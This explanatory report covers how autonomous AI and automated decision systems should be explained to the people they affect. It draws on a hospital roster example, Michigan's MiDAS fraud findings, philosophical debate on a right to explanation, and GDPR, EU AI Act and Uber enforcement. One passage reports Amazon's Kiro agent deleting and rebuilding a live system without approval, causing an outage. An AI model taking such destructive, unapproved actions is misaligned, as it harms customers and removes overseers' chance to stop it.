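# Explaining Autonomous AI Systems to the People They Affect

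## What it means for an AI system to act without human review, and who needs to understand it

An AI system acts without human review when no one who could change its action checks it before it takes effect. For example, a program may refuse a loan, a driverless car may continue without braking, or a software assistant may send a payment, and a person sees the result only afterwards or not at all. To count as a reviewer, a person must have enough information and time to judge the action, and the authority to change it.

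People are affected when a system's action helps or harms their interests, whether or not they use the system or know that it exists. Most have no technical training. They may want to know what happened to them, why, and what they can do about it. Engineers have written standards for explaining such actions, regulators have published guidance, and philosophers and psychologists have long studied what people accept as an explanation in ordinary life.

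Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human review. The term does not imply free will or moral status. Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that the researchers Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment. The car industry also grades driving automation by level. The newest scales cover AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service.

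*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a program that only does arithmetic run all day unsupervised. Outsiders who know how capable a system is therefore still know little about whether anyone checks its work. The paper ranks autonomy by how involved the user is, but the user can be another AI system, so an agent can rank low on the scale even when no human reviews its work.

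### One roster, three arrangements

A hospital roster illustrates the differences. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) presents a program that gives each nurse a shift or a rest day for every day of the month. It adds up penalty points for broken rules and looks for the roster with the fewest. An understaffed shift adds five points plus one for each missing nurse. Splitting a nurse's two weekly days off adds three, as does going against a nurse's recorded preference. In the sample month, February 2024, nurse Zelda has two recorded preferences, for day shifts and for Saturday as her first day off, and she gets both every week. Nurse Howard has no recorded preferences. He gets early mornings, evenings and four nights, including a night shift on Friday the 2nd followed by an early-morning shift on Saturday.

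Theirs is a research program, but suppose that a hospital puts it to work on a ward.

If a person must approve each action, the program only proposes shifts, and nobody's schedule changes until the ward manager decides. She opens the draft, sees Howard's Friday and Saturday shifts, asks him whether he can manage them, and changes them or leaves them as they are.

In some systems, the program acts without prior approval while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a program publishes a hospital roster and rearranges it as nurses call in sick, while the manager follows the changes on a screen. How well this protects Howard, one of the nurses, depends on timing. If the program moves a shift that is ten days away, the manager has ten days to notice. If it calls him in for tonight, he may be on the bus before she sees the change, and she can only make it up to him later.

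If no person checks the program's actions before they take effect, it publishes and rearranges the schedule on its own, and the manager finds out when somebody complains. She may still correct the problem, but only after Howard has worked the shift.

Feng and colleagues divide the same range more finely, into five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Operators, collaborators and consultants all help direct the work. An approver steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle or reaches an action that needs approval. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The ward manager at her screen is an observer, if she is watching it. The approver is harder to place, because a human reviews the actions that need approval but nothing in between. It therefore makes more sense to ask which arrangement covers a given action than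 which one covers a given system. Much also depends on whether the agent stops at the right moments. Feng and colleagues list that as an open problem, and Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's digest of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), counts as a myth the belief that systems reliably hand over to humans in unusual situations, since most cannot detect their own limits well enough to do so.

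If a manager approves everything as a formality, the case should be counted as one without human review, even if the workflow diagram shows a check. Suppose she has thirty rosters to sign by noon, sees only the finished grids, and signs them all. She signs before the rosters take effect, as she would in a proper check, but any roster the program produced would have reached Howard unchanged. His situation is the same as if the program had published directly, except that a name at the bottom now suggests that somebody thought about the roster.

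European data protection guidance is consistent with this. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision remains "solely automated", the legal term for a decision without meaningful human involvement, if a person routinely signs off on it without actually influencing the result. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), drawing on the same EDPS report, lists what would make the manager's signature count: the power to override the system, access to the information needed for an evaluation, and the authority to act without fear of repercussions. DLA Piper, another law firm, commenting on a later checklist from EDPS (2026), warns that a governance document may place a person "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person little time or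 information.

It is hard to measure how often approval is a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's programming agent reject 39% of its plans, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. The low figure is consistent with people having stopped reading the requests, but it does not prove that they have, since most single actions may well be harmless.

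Many users also stop approving actions individually. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, which found that new users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions and that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual, although The Decoder's account of the same study describes the increase as small. These users now watch the agent instead of approving its actions, but they chose the tool and can stop it when they like, while Howard can do neither.

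### Who has a stake, and what each group needs to know

Several people besides Howard have an interest in what the roster program does, and they need different information. The IEEE, a professional body of engineers that also writes technical standards, addresses such stakeholders in IEEE 7001, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. The draft names five stakeholder groups and sets a separate scale of transparency levels for each.

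| Group | What the group needs, according to Winfield and colleagues | On the hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Users | What the system is doing and why, in terms simple enough to let them predict its behaviour | The ward manager |
| The public and bystanders | That they are dealing with a machine, what data it collects, and roughly how such systems work | Patients and visitors |
| Safety certifiers | Evidence that the system works correctly and suits its purpose | Whoever clears the program for hospital use |
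| Accident investigators | The events before and during an accident and, ideally, the system's internal decision process | A team examining harm to a patient on an understaffed night |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The findings of investigators and certifiers, and how the maker manages quality and risk | Counsel in a dispute about that night |

The published standard keeps these groups, though IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the last one more broadly, as expert advisors in administrative actions or litigation. According to the same page, the recorders in some driverless cars captured what went wrong in an accident but not why, whereas an airliner's black box gives investigators the data to work out the cause. Investigators therefore need much more detail than anyone else, and that detail would be of no use to a nurse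 who wants to know about Friday night.

Howard doesn't fit the scheme well. He is not the user, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and on the ward that is the manager. He could count as a member of the public, but for the public the draft mostly requires a system to identify itself as a machine and give warnings and information about the data it records. The function that answers "why did you just do that?" is among the provisions for users. The draft defines explainability as something owed to non-experts in general, so it doesn't exclude Howard, but it has no separate category for people affected by someone else's system.

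That position is common, and it differs from the user's in several ways. Howard did not choose the program and cannot adjust it. Somebody else decided that a nurse's preference weighs three points and an understaffed shift at least six. If the roster arrives under the manager's name, he may not know that a program drew it up. People can be even further removed from a system when agents call on other agents. Feng and colleagues describe a person who asks a chatbot a medical question, which the chatbot passes to a specialised medical agent. The medical agent's user is then the chatbot rather than the person with the medical problem.

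Research has paid more attention to users than to people affected by systems they don't use. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 people who build products with it and 56 policymakers about which kinds of transparency they considered important and which they thought they had. End users were the most underserved of the three groups. The survey did not include affected non-users as a group, so it cannot show whether they fare worse than end users, but they seem unlikely to fare better.

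Adding a sixth group to the standard would help only partly, because affected people also differ among themselves. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) argues that designers should identify the stakeholders before choosing a technical method, and notes that even members of one group may disagree about what counts as meaningful transparency. Howard may care about one Saturday morning, while a colleague may suspect that the program gives the worst shifts to part-timers, which an explanation of a single shift could not confirm or rule out.

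### What counts as an explanation

The most widely useful account of explanation for these purposes comes from outside computing. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, partly because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He argues that the people who understand a system best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay person.

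In Miller's survey, an explanation is first an account of causes, which answers a why-question by giving some of the history that led to an event. The word also covers an exchange in which an explainer tells a particular listener enough to understand those causes. The explainer chooses what to say based on what he or she believes the listener already knows. A true statement that explains the roster to the manager may therefore not explain it to Howard.

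Miller's survey also found that people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they often leave the other thing unsaid. He calls the event that occurred the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Howard asks why he is on nights. If he means "rather than Zelda", a good answer is that the program has a recorded preference for day shifts from her but none from him. If he means "on the 2nd rather than the 9th", that answer doesn't help, because his lack of a recorded preference applies to both dates.

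People also don't expect an explanation to include every cause. A full explanation of Howard's night shift would include twenty rules, every colleague's preferences and the minimum staffing of each shift. Listeners want one or two causes that explain why one thing happened rather than another, and Miller adds that they find a cause more satisfying than a probability. Telling Howard that nurses without recorded preferences work nights more often would leave him asking why.

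Choosing which causes to mention leaves room for abuse. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is a good one but does not necessarily report how the system reached it. "Somebody has to cover the nights" justifies the shift but does not explain why Howard was assigned to it. Miller also observes that the explainer and the recipient may want different things, and that an explainer who wants to win trust may do so more easily with a convincing account than with the true cause. A user who works with a system every day has some chance of noticing this, but an affected person who sees one result has very little.

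People also use the word "explanation" for answers to different questions. A leaflet on the penalty points would explain how the program works in general. It would apply to every nurse on the ward, but Howard would have to redo the calculation to explain his own Friday night. Miller concentrates on explanations of particular events, which he calls everyday explanations, because he argues that users lose trust when they cannot make sense of behaviour they have observed.

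Even a perfect explanation of why Howard got the shift would not cover whether he can swap it, whom he should ask and by when, or whether March will look the same unless he records a preference. The manager probably knows more about these consequences and procedures than the program contains. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) partly addresses this problem with a design for a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store. Its operator can ask why it took one route instead of another. An inspector can also ask why it *can't* go to a certain spot, and the software then tests the instruction without moving the robot and reports which rule or obstacle blocks it. A nurse could ask the same sort of question about day shifts in March.

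Disclosure is different from all of this. A line at the foot of the roster stating that software produced it gives Howard a fact he needs, because otherwise he would not know there was a program to ask about. But the line does not explain why the roster came out as it did. Giving him the program's complete log would still be disclosure. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters of the IEEE standard debated whether a log is enough or whether people need the information in context. Context makes a log usable, but it also adds an interpretation that the system itself generates, which can introduce errors or bias.

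Monitoring means checking what a system does, continuously or from time to time, during the action or after it. The manager's screen and a monthly count of short-notice changes are both forms of monitoring. Monitoring may reveal a faulty rule that no single nurse could have spotted, and it may let somebody stop the program before the next bad roster goes out. But Howard learns nothing from it unless the manager tells him what she saw.

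## Why people need more explanation when no human checks the action

A ward manager who checks the roster before it goes out catches mistakes. She can also tell Howard why he is on nights, and make an exception that the rules don't provide for, perhaps because his daughter is ill. He can go to her if he thinks the roster is wrong. If the program publishes the roster without her, nobody does any of this unless the hospital arranges for it.

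The argument for giving Howard more explanation is that once the manager no longer looks, he may be the only person with a reason to examine his shifts. To do that, he needs to know that a program drew up the roster, what information it used about him and which rule put him on nights, all of which he could previously leave to her. The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that she really did check, that someone will correct a mistake once he finds it, and that the hospital hasn't replaced her work with something else, such as better testing.

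### What an explanation can replace

Giving reasons is the easiest of the manager's tasks to automate. The program can print a reason beside every shift, perhaps more reliably than a busy manager would. Some actions hardly need a reason. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on generative AI in public administration, gives the example of a driver filmed by a camera running a red light, for whom a simple description of what happened is enough.

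An explanation can replace only part of the manager's error checking. Howard sometimes knows things she doesn't, such as that he never agreed to swap a shift. But he has to read the explanation, understand it and complain, and by then the roster is already in force. He will also look only for mistakes that hurt him. If the program wrongly gives Zelda two extra Saturdays off, an explanation is unlikely to make her report it.

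Howard can learn from an explanation that the program doesn't account for family illness, such as a sick child. This helps him only if somebody has the authority to make an exception and change his shift.

An explanation can't fully replace a person to appeal to. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* quotes an Indiana state senator on what happened when the state automated its decisions about welfare eligibility. People received denial notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Before automation, they could phone their caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing. "Now they don't have anyone to call," the senator said. A notice that named the missing signature would have made many of those calls unnecessary, but it would not have helped someone who had signed the form and needed an official to find it.

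### When a system acts instead of advising

When a person reviews an AI agent's proposals, that reviewer most needs them explained. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) say the explanation should include the agent's reason for proposing the action, the data it used, and whether anyone can undo the action. If an organisation removes the reviewer, nobody needs that information before the action, but the people it affects need it afterwards. They usually know far less about the system than the reviewer did.

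People may also learn of the action only after the damage is done. According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon's programming agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in an online service in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking for approval or alerting an engineer, causing a 13-hour outage. The affected customers, in mainland China, had not chosen the tool and had no chance to object. An explanation could have helped them understand what had failed and whether to expect it again, though it could not have prevented the outage. Amazon blamed user error because an engineer's permissions were too broad, whereas Medsker and Virmani blame the design that let the agent act on those permissions.

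Mistakes in an agent's early steps carry over into later ones. This is one reason Jang and Sundar (2026) argue, in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, that agents need less routine conversation with their users but more explanation. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 18% of its runs will contain at least one error. Someone who sees only the last step may find nothing wrong with it, because it follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

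### An invented example

The following example uses invented figures to show what determines how much of a reviewer's work explanations could take over. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 2,000 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors stops 1,200 and leaves 800 in place. Now suppose the organisation removes the reviewer and relies on people to challenge the decisions that wrong them.

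| Arrangement | Wrong decisions that stand |
|---|---|
| A reviewer catches 60% of errors | 800 |
| No reviewer, and nobody challenges a decision | 2,000 |
| No reviewer, 5% of those wronged challenge successfully | 1,900 |
| No reviewer, better explanations raise this to 20% | 1,600 |
| No reviewer, 60% of those wronged challenge successfully | 800 |

In this example, better explanations quadruple the number of successful challenges but still leave twice as many errors uncorrected as the reviewer did. To match the reviewer, explanations would have to help 60% of the people wronged notice the error, object and win. Even then, they would be worse off, because the reviewer stops an error before it takes effect, while a challenge corrects it afterwards.

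The table leaves out one advantage of explanations. A reviewer who works through cases one at a time may correct the same mistake a thousand times without asking what causes it. If explanations help a few people show that the rule behind these decisions is wrong, the organisation can fix it for everyone, including those who never complained. The benefit then depends much less on how many people challenge the decisions made about them.

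### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency tried something close to this in October 2013, when it began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The program searched benefit claims for discrepancies, could find a claimant guilty of fraud, and could then start collecting money from the claimant.

According to court records, the program compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that it averaged a person's income over a quarter and spread it across every week, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Someone who earned $2,600 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $200 a week while unemployed. The mismatch triggered a multiple-choice questionnaire, and the person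 had ten days to reply. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud. So did failing to return the form, according to Justia's summary of a later ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The program then sent out a notice and began collection, which could include taking wages and tax refunds. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, another ruling in the litigation, available on Justia, states that a human could carry out any of these stages except generating the questionnaire, so officials did handle some cases.

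The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed the findings in 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer alone had resolved, and in 44% of the 22,589 cases referred to an investigator. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives a total of about 44,000 reversals.

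The difference between 85% and 44% is consistent with human review catching many errors, but the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the cases it referred may have been stronger to begin with. The 44% is still a poor result for the investigators. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

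Reports on MiDAS often give a higher error rate of 93%. The University of Michigan's STPP policy programme (2024) applies it to the system as a whole. The figure comes from an earlier, smaller review in which the state looked at 22,427 automated findings and judged 20,965 of them not to be fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The 85% from the completed review is the better estimate for cases that the computer resolved alone.

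The agency counted only 4,955 fraud cases that claimants resolved through appeals, about 7% of all the findings in the period. Those who did appeal had good prospects. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Poor explanations were probably part of the reason so few people appealed. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeal ruling, reports that MiDAS did not tell claimants the basis for suspecting them. A 2016 state audit concluded that the agency needed to explain its fraud accusations better, as FOX 17 reported in *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*,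 the judge found that the forms did not adequately inform claimants of the fraud accusations.

The cases of two claimants in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) show the limits of better explanations. Teddy Broe did not respond to the finding against him because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. Better wording would not have helped him. He learned too late that the agency wanted more than $8,000, and it took his tax refunds in May 2015. Grant Bauserman did see his notices, which demanded $19,910, and he protested in time. The agency still took his tax refund more than six months later, then decided in September 2015 that he had done nothing wrong. He knew enough to object, but nobody with authority looked at his objection before the agency collected. Both men eventually got their money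 back.

Claimants could phone agency staff, but the staff could not always help. The head of the agency's collections unit testified that callers with questions about the finding itself had to hang up and dial customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. She also had no power to stop a collection.

The automatic findings ended in August 2015. The agency's director testified that she had the feature switched off after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, a federal official wrote to her that an automated system may not make such a finding, and that claimants must have a chance to rebut the allegations before any finding. Michigan's Supreme Court later ruled that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their rights, and the state settled for $20 million. A separate suit against two of the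 agency's supervisors failed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that the remaining plaintiffs had received several procedural protections before losing any benefits, and had not shown that these procedures violated clearly established law.

The most useful explanation for many claimants would have been a short one, the same for everyone, saying that the program assumes they earned their income evenly across the quarter. Vredenburgh describes a case in Australia, where the government used a similar averaging method to calculate welfare debts. After public campaigns explained the method, people with seasonal or irregular work could contest their debts without a detailed account of their own case.

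### Whether people have a right to an explanation

Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to an explanation from institutions they can't avoid and that hold power over them, such as a benefits agency. She holds that a right must protect an important interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and do so without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to have a say in the rules, adapt one's behaviour to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of these, because he never learns what he is accused of or how the court works.

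Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of a mistake is not enough. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence would not have known that it mattered, and would have needed to hear why the employers considered the test relevant.

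Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their main rules and the reasons for them, and provide free experts to help people use this information. She doesn't ask for a detailed history of every decision, because explanations have to be understandable as well as true, and tailoring them to each person would cost too much. Where an institution distributes serious harms or entitlements, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to comply. Vredenburgh states that her argument doesn't depend on complaints unique to algorithms. It also applies to human bureaucracies, such as the court that tries Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. Her argument therefore shows why people need explanations from powerful institutions, but not why they need more when a human stops checking. That conclusion also requires the premise that the human was protecting them in some way.

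The philosopher Seth Lazar starts from political power instead of the individual's interests. As MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises his view, people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and opaque computer systems may make this impossible. Those who hold such power therefore owe an explanation to the public they govern as well as to the person a decision affects. In Michigan, explaining the averaging rule publicly in 2013 would have let lawyers, journalists and legislators object to it before most claimants received a notice. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, add an argument based on trust, and address businesses that carry out algorithmic decisions with little or no human involvement.

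Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most versions of the right. They argue that these are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some other measure at securing what people want from them. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable uses of science in public policy. They accept that occasionally only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

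The Michigan case gives them some support, since the agency's own review, not the explanations, reversed some 44,000 findings. But the review finished two years after the automatic findings had stopped, and people like Broe had lost money in the meantime. Vredenburgh would also accept part of the objection. She writes that an explanation can't overturn a refusal of benefits without an appeals process, but that an appeals process doesn't help people who don't know whether they should appeal. Karlan and Kugelberg's argument is strongest where an organisation will find and correct its errors without hearing from the people affected. Their argument from rarity depends on how often that happens.

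Scott Robbins, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), argues that the demand for explicable AI has the wrong target, because the need for an explanation depends on a decision's context and the harm it can do, not on what kind of decision-maker produced it. He adds that an explanation is useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, and in that case we could write them into an ordinary program instead of using an opaque one. The Michigan system was an ordinary program in this sense. It followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions and answers written by people, yet claimants still couldn't tell what had gone wrong. A simple method makes an explanation possible, but somebody still has to give it. Robbins's first point is harder to answer, because a false accusation of fraud does the same harm whether an official or a program makes it. Someone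 who thinks autonomy increases the need for explanation can reply that when no human checks the action, the mistake is less likely to be caught before it reaches the person accused.

Other critics would rather judge a system by its results. Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends evaluating outcomes instead. In the invented example, cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.8% would leave 800 wrong decisions, the same number as the reviewer left, without anyone having to read anything. That is a strong argument for spending money on accuracy before explanations. But an organisation can only know its error rate if somebody finds out which decisions were wrong, and the people affected often hold the missing facts. Michigan's director testified that she had been unaware of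 any "issues" with MiDAS despite the bad press. Greater accuracy also doesn't help the 800 people whose decisions are still wrong. They need a way to get the decision changed, and Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm*, doubt that a right to an explanation is the remedy most of them want. A person who has lost a tax refund may reasonably care more about getting it back than about understanding why they lost it.

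### What researchers have measured

In a 2020 survey of public attitudes by Australia's privacy regulator, a large majority wanted a right to know when an organisation uses AI to make a decision that affects them. This shows demand for disclosure, but not that people need more explanation as human review decreases, because the survey did not compare decisions with different amounts of review. Respondents might have wanted the same information about an official's decision.

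Experiments that compare human and automated government decisions come somewhat closer. Giving reasons makes both kinds of decision seem fairer, and reasons that fit the individual case close most of the gap in perceived fairness between them. This suggests that explanations can offset some of people's unease about automation. But a decision can seem fair and still be wrong, and the participants did not have to find an error or win an appeal. The experiments also compare officials with machines, so they don't show what a human check adds to a machine's decision.

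No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people affected by someone else's system need more explanation as its autonomy rises. The claim rests mainly on reasoning about what reviewers do, together with cases such as Michigan's, where the agency changed several things at once. Jang and Sundar call their paper a position paper and ask for more user studies. In a direct test, researchers would give people the same automated decisions, some of them wrong, and vary both the explanation and whether a competent person had checked the decision first. They would then count how many errors remained and how many people could correct them.

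## What the law lets affected people demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people extra rights when no human takes a meaningful part in an important decision about them. Newer laws in the EU, Australia, California and the UK partly overlap with it. The laws differ in which decisions they cover, how much an organisation must explain, and whether it can avoid the duty by adding a human reviewer.

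### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. The controller must inform people without waiting for a request, under Article 13 when it collects data directly from them and under Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 14 usually gives it up to a month to do so. Article 15 lets people ask what data the controller holds about them, where the data came from and who has received it. The controller normally has a month to reply.

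Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR each require a controller that makes solely automated decisions with serious effects to disclose this, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the likely consequences for the person. A notice under Article 13 or 14 usually arrives before any decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. A person can make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when there is a result to explain.

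Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must also let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding, and scholars argued for years over whether the regulation gave people a right to one.

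Howard would have trouble using any of this, because a court would probably not treat losing one night shift as comparable to losing a loan or a job. He would have a much better case if a program kept withdrawing his shifts until his pay fell. A commentary in the National Law Review lists allocating and withdrawing shifts among the uses that businesses should check. The GDPR also offers little to people when a system harms them without using their data. For example, the customers who lost service when Amazon's programming agent deleted a live system could not have used these articles to find out why.

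### Two rulings on what counts as a decision and as an explanation

In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had rejected a loan applicant who had a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would get no explanation, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it.

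*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) concerned what the answer must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, how it had reached its result. The Court held that Article 15 gives her a right to an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet must give her a concise, understandable description of the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must allow her to check the data, state her view and contest the decision.

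Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The Court suggested that the company could tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access when a trade secret is at stake.

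The word "actually" makes the ruling strict. A plausible account of how credit checks usually work would not comply if the system had done something else with this customer's data. But she can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is true, so a false but readable one may serve the company just as well unless a regulator or court compares it with the system.

### The Uber case

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to monitor its drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. The software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected suspected fraud, such as apparent detours to raise the fare or acceptance of trips that drivers didn't seem to intend to complete. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary from October 2026, low ratings also led to automatic suspension and, if they persisted,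 to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed.

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 French Uber drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It fined Uber twice over the complaint, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. In August 2026 it announced a third fine, of €824,990,000, for the automated deactivations.

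The authority found two violations. Uber had made decisions that cost drivers their income, with what CNIL calls a "complete absence of human intervention", and it had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, a trade press report, puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. It also says that the published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two violations, so it is unclear how much Uber would have to pay for the missing information alone.

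Uber rejects the decision. It told the Reuters reporter Toby Sterling that the fine was disproportionate, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports instead that Uber "no longer" closes accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would imply that it once did. Sterling's wording is probably closer to what Uber claims, because Gore-Langton draws on the company's statement to Reuters.

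Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes the fraud suspensions that prompted many of the complaints. The Dutch authority has not published a total.

The European Data Protection Board states that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and that no court had given a final decision by 8 October 2026. No later ruling appears to have been reported. Courts often reduce or overturn large GDPR fines, so this one is still provisional. None of the fine goes to the drivers. Six years after the original complaint, PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain data about the decisions, told Sterling it was preparing a class action for compensation.

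### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a human made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

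The right covers only systems on the Act's high-risk list. The list includes systems used for recruitment and certain other purposes at work, credit scoring, access to education and public benefits, and parts of policing, migration and justice. Article 86 excludes listed systems that run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so people with a claim under GDPR Article 15 may have to use that instead.

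The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Until then, a job applicant whom a manager rejects on an AI system's advice has no right to an explanation under Article 86. Article 22 doesn't apply either if the manager really considered the application.

### Australia, California and the United Kingdom

From 10 December 2026, Australia requires organisations to disclose certain uses of automated decision-making in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must list the kinds of information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved, and separate the decisions the program makes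 alone from those it contributes to. Someone who has been refused can learn from the policy that a program may have been involved, but not the reason for the refusal. The policy's usefulness also depends on how it's written. An Australian review has examined what government agencies publish about their automated decisions.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology require much more from the businesses they cover. From 1 January 2027, they apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about finance, housing, education, work or health care. The business must tell people beforehand why it uses the technology and how it works. Afterwards, people can ask what logic produced their own result and how the business used that result. They can often opt out, although a business may refuse if it lets them appeal to someone with the authority to overturn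 the decision.

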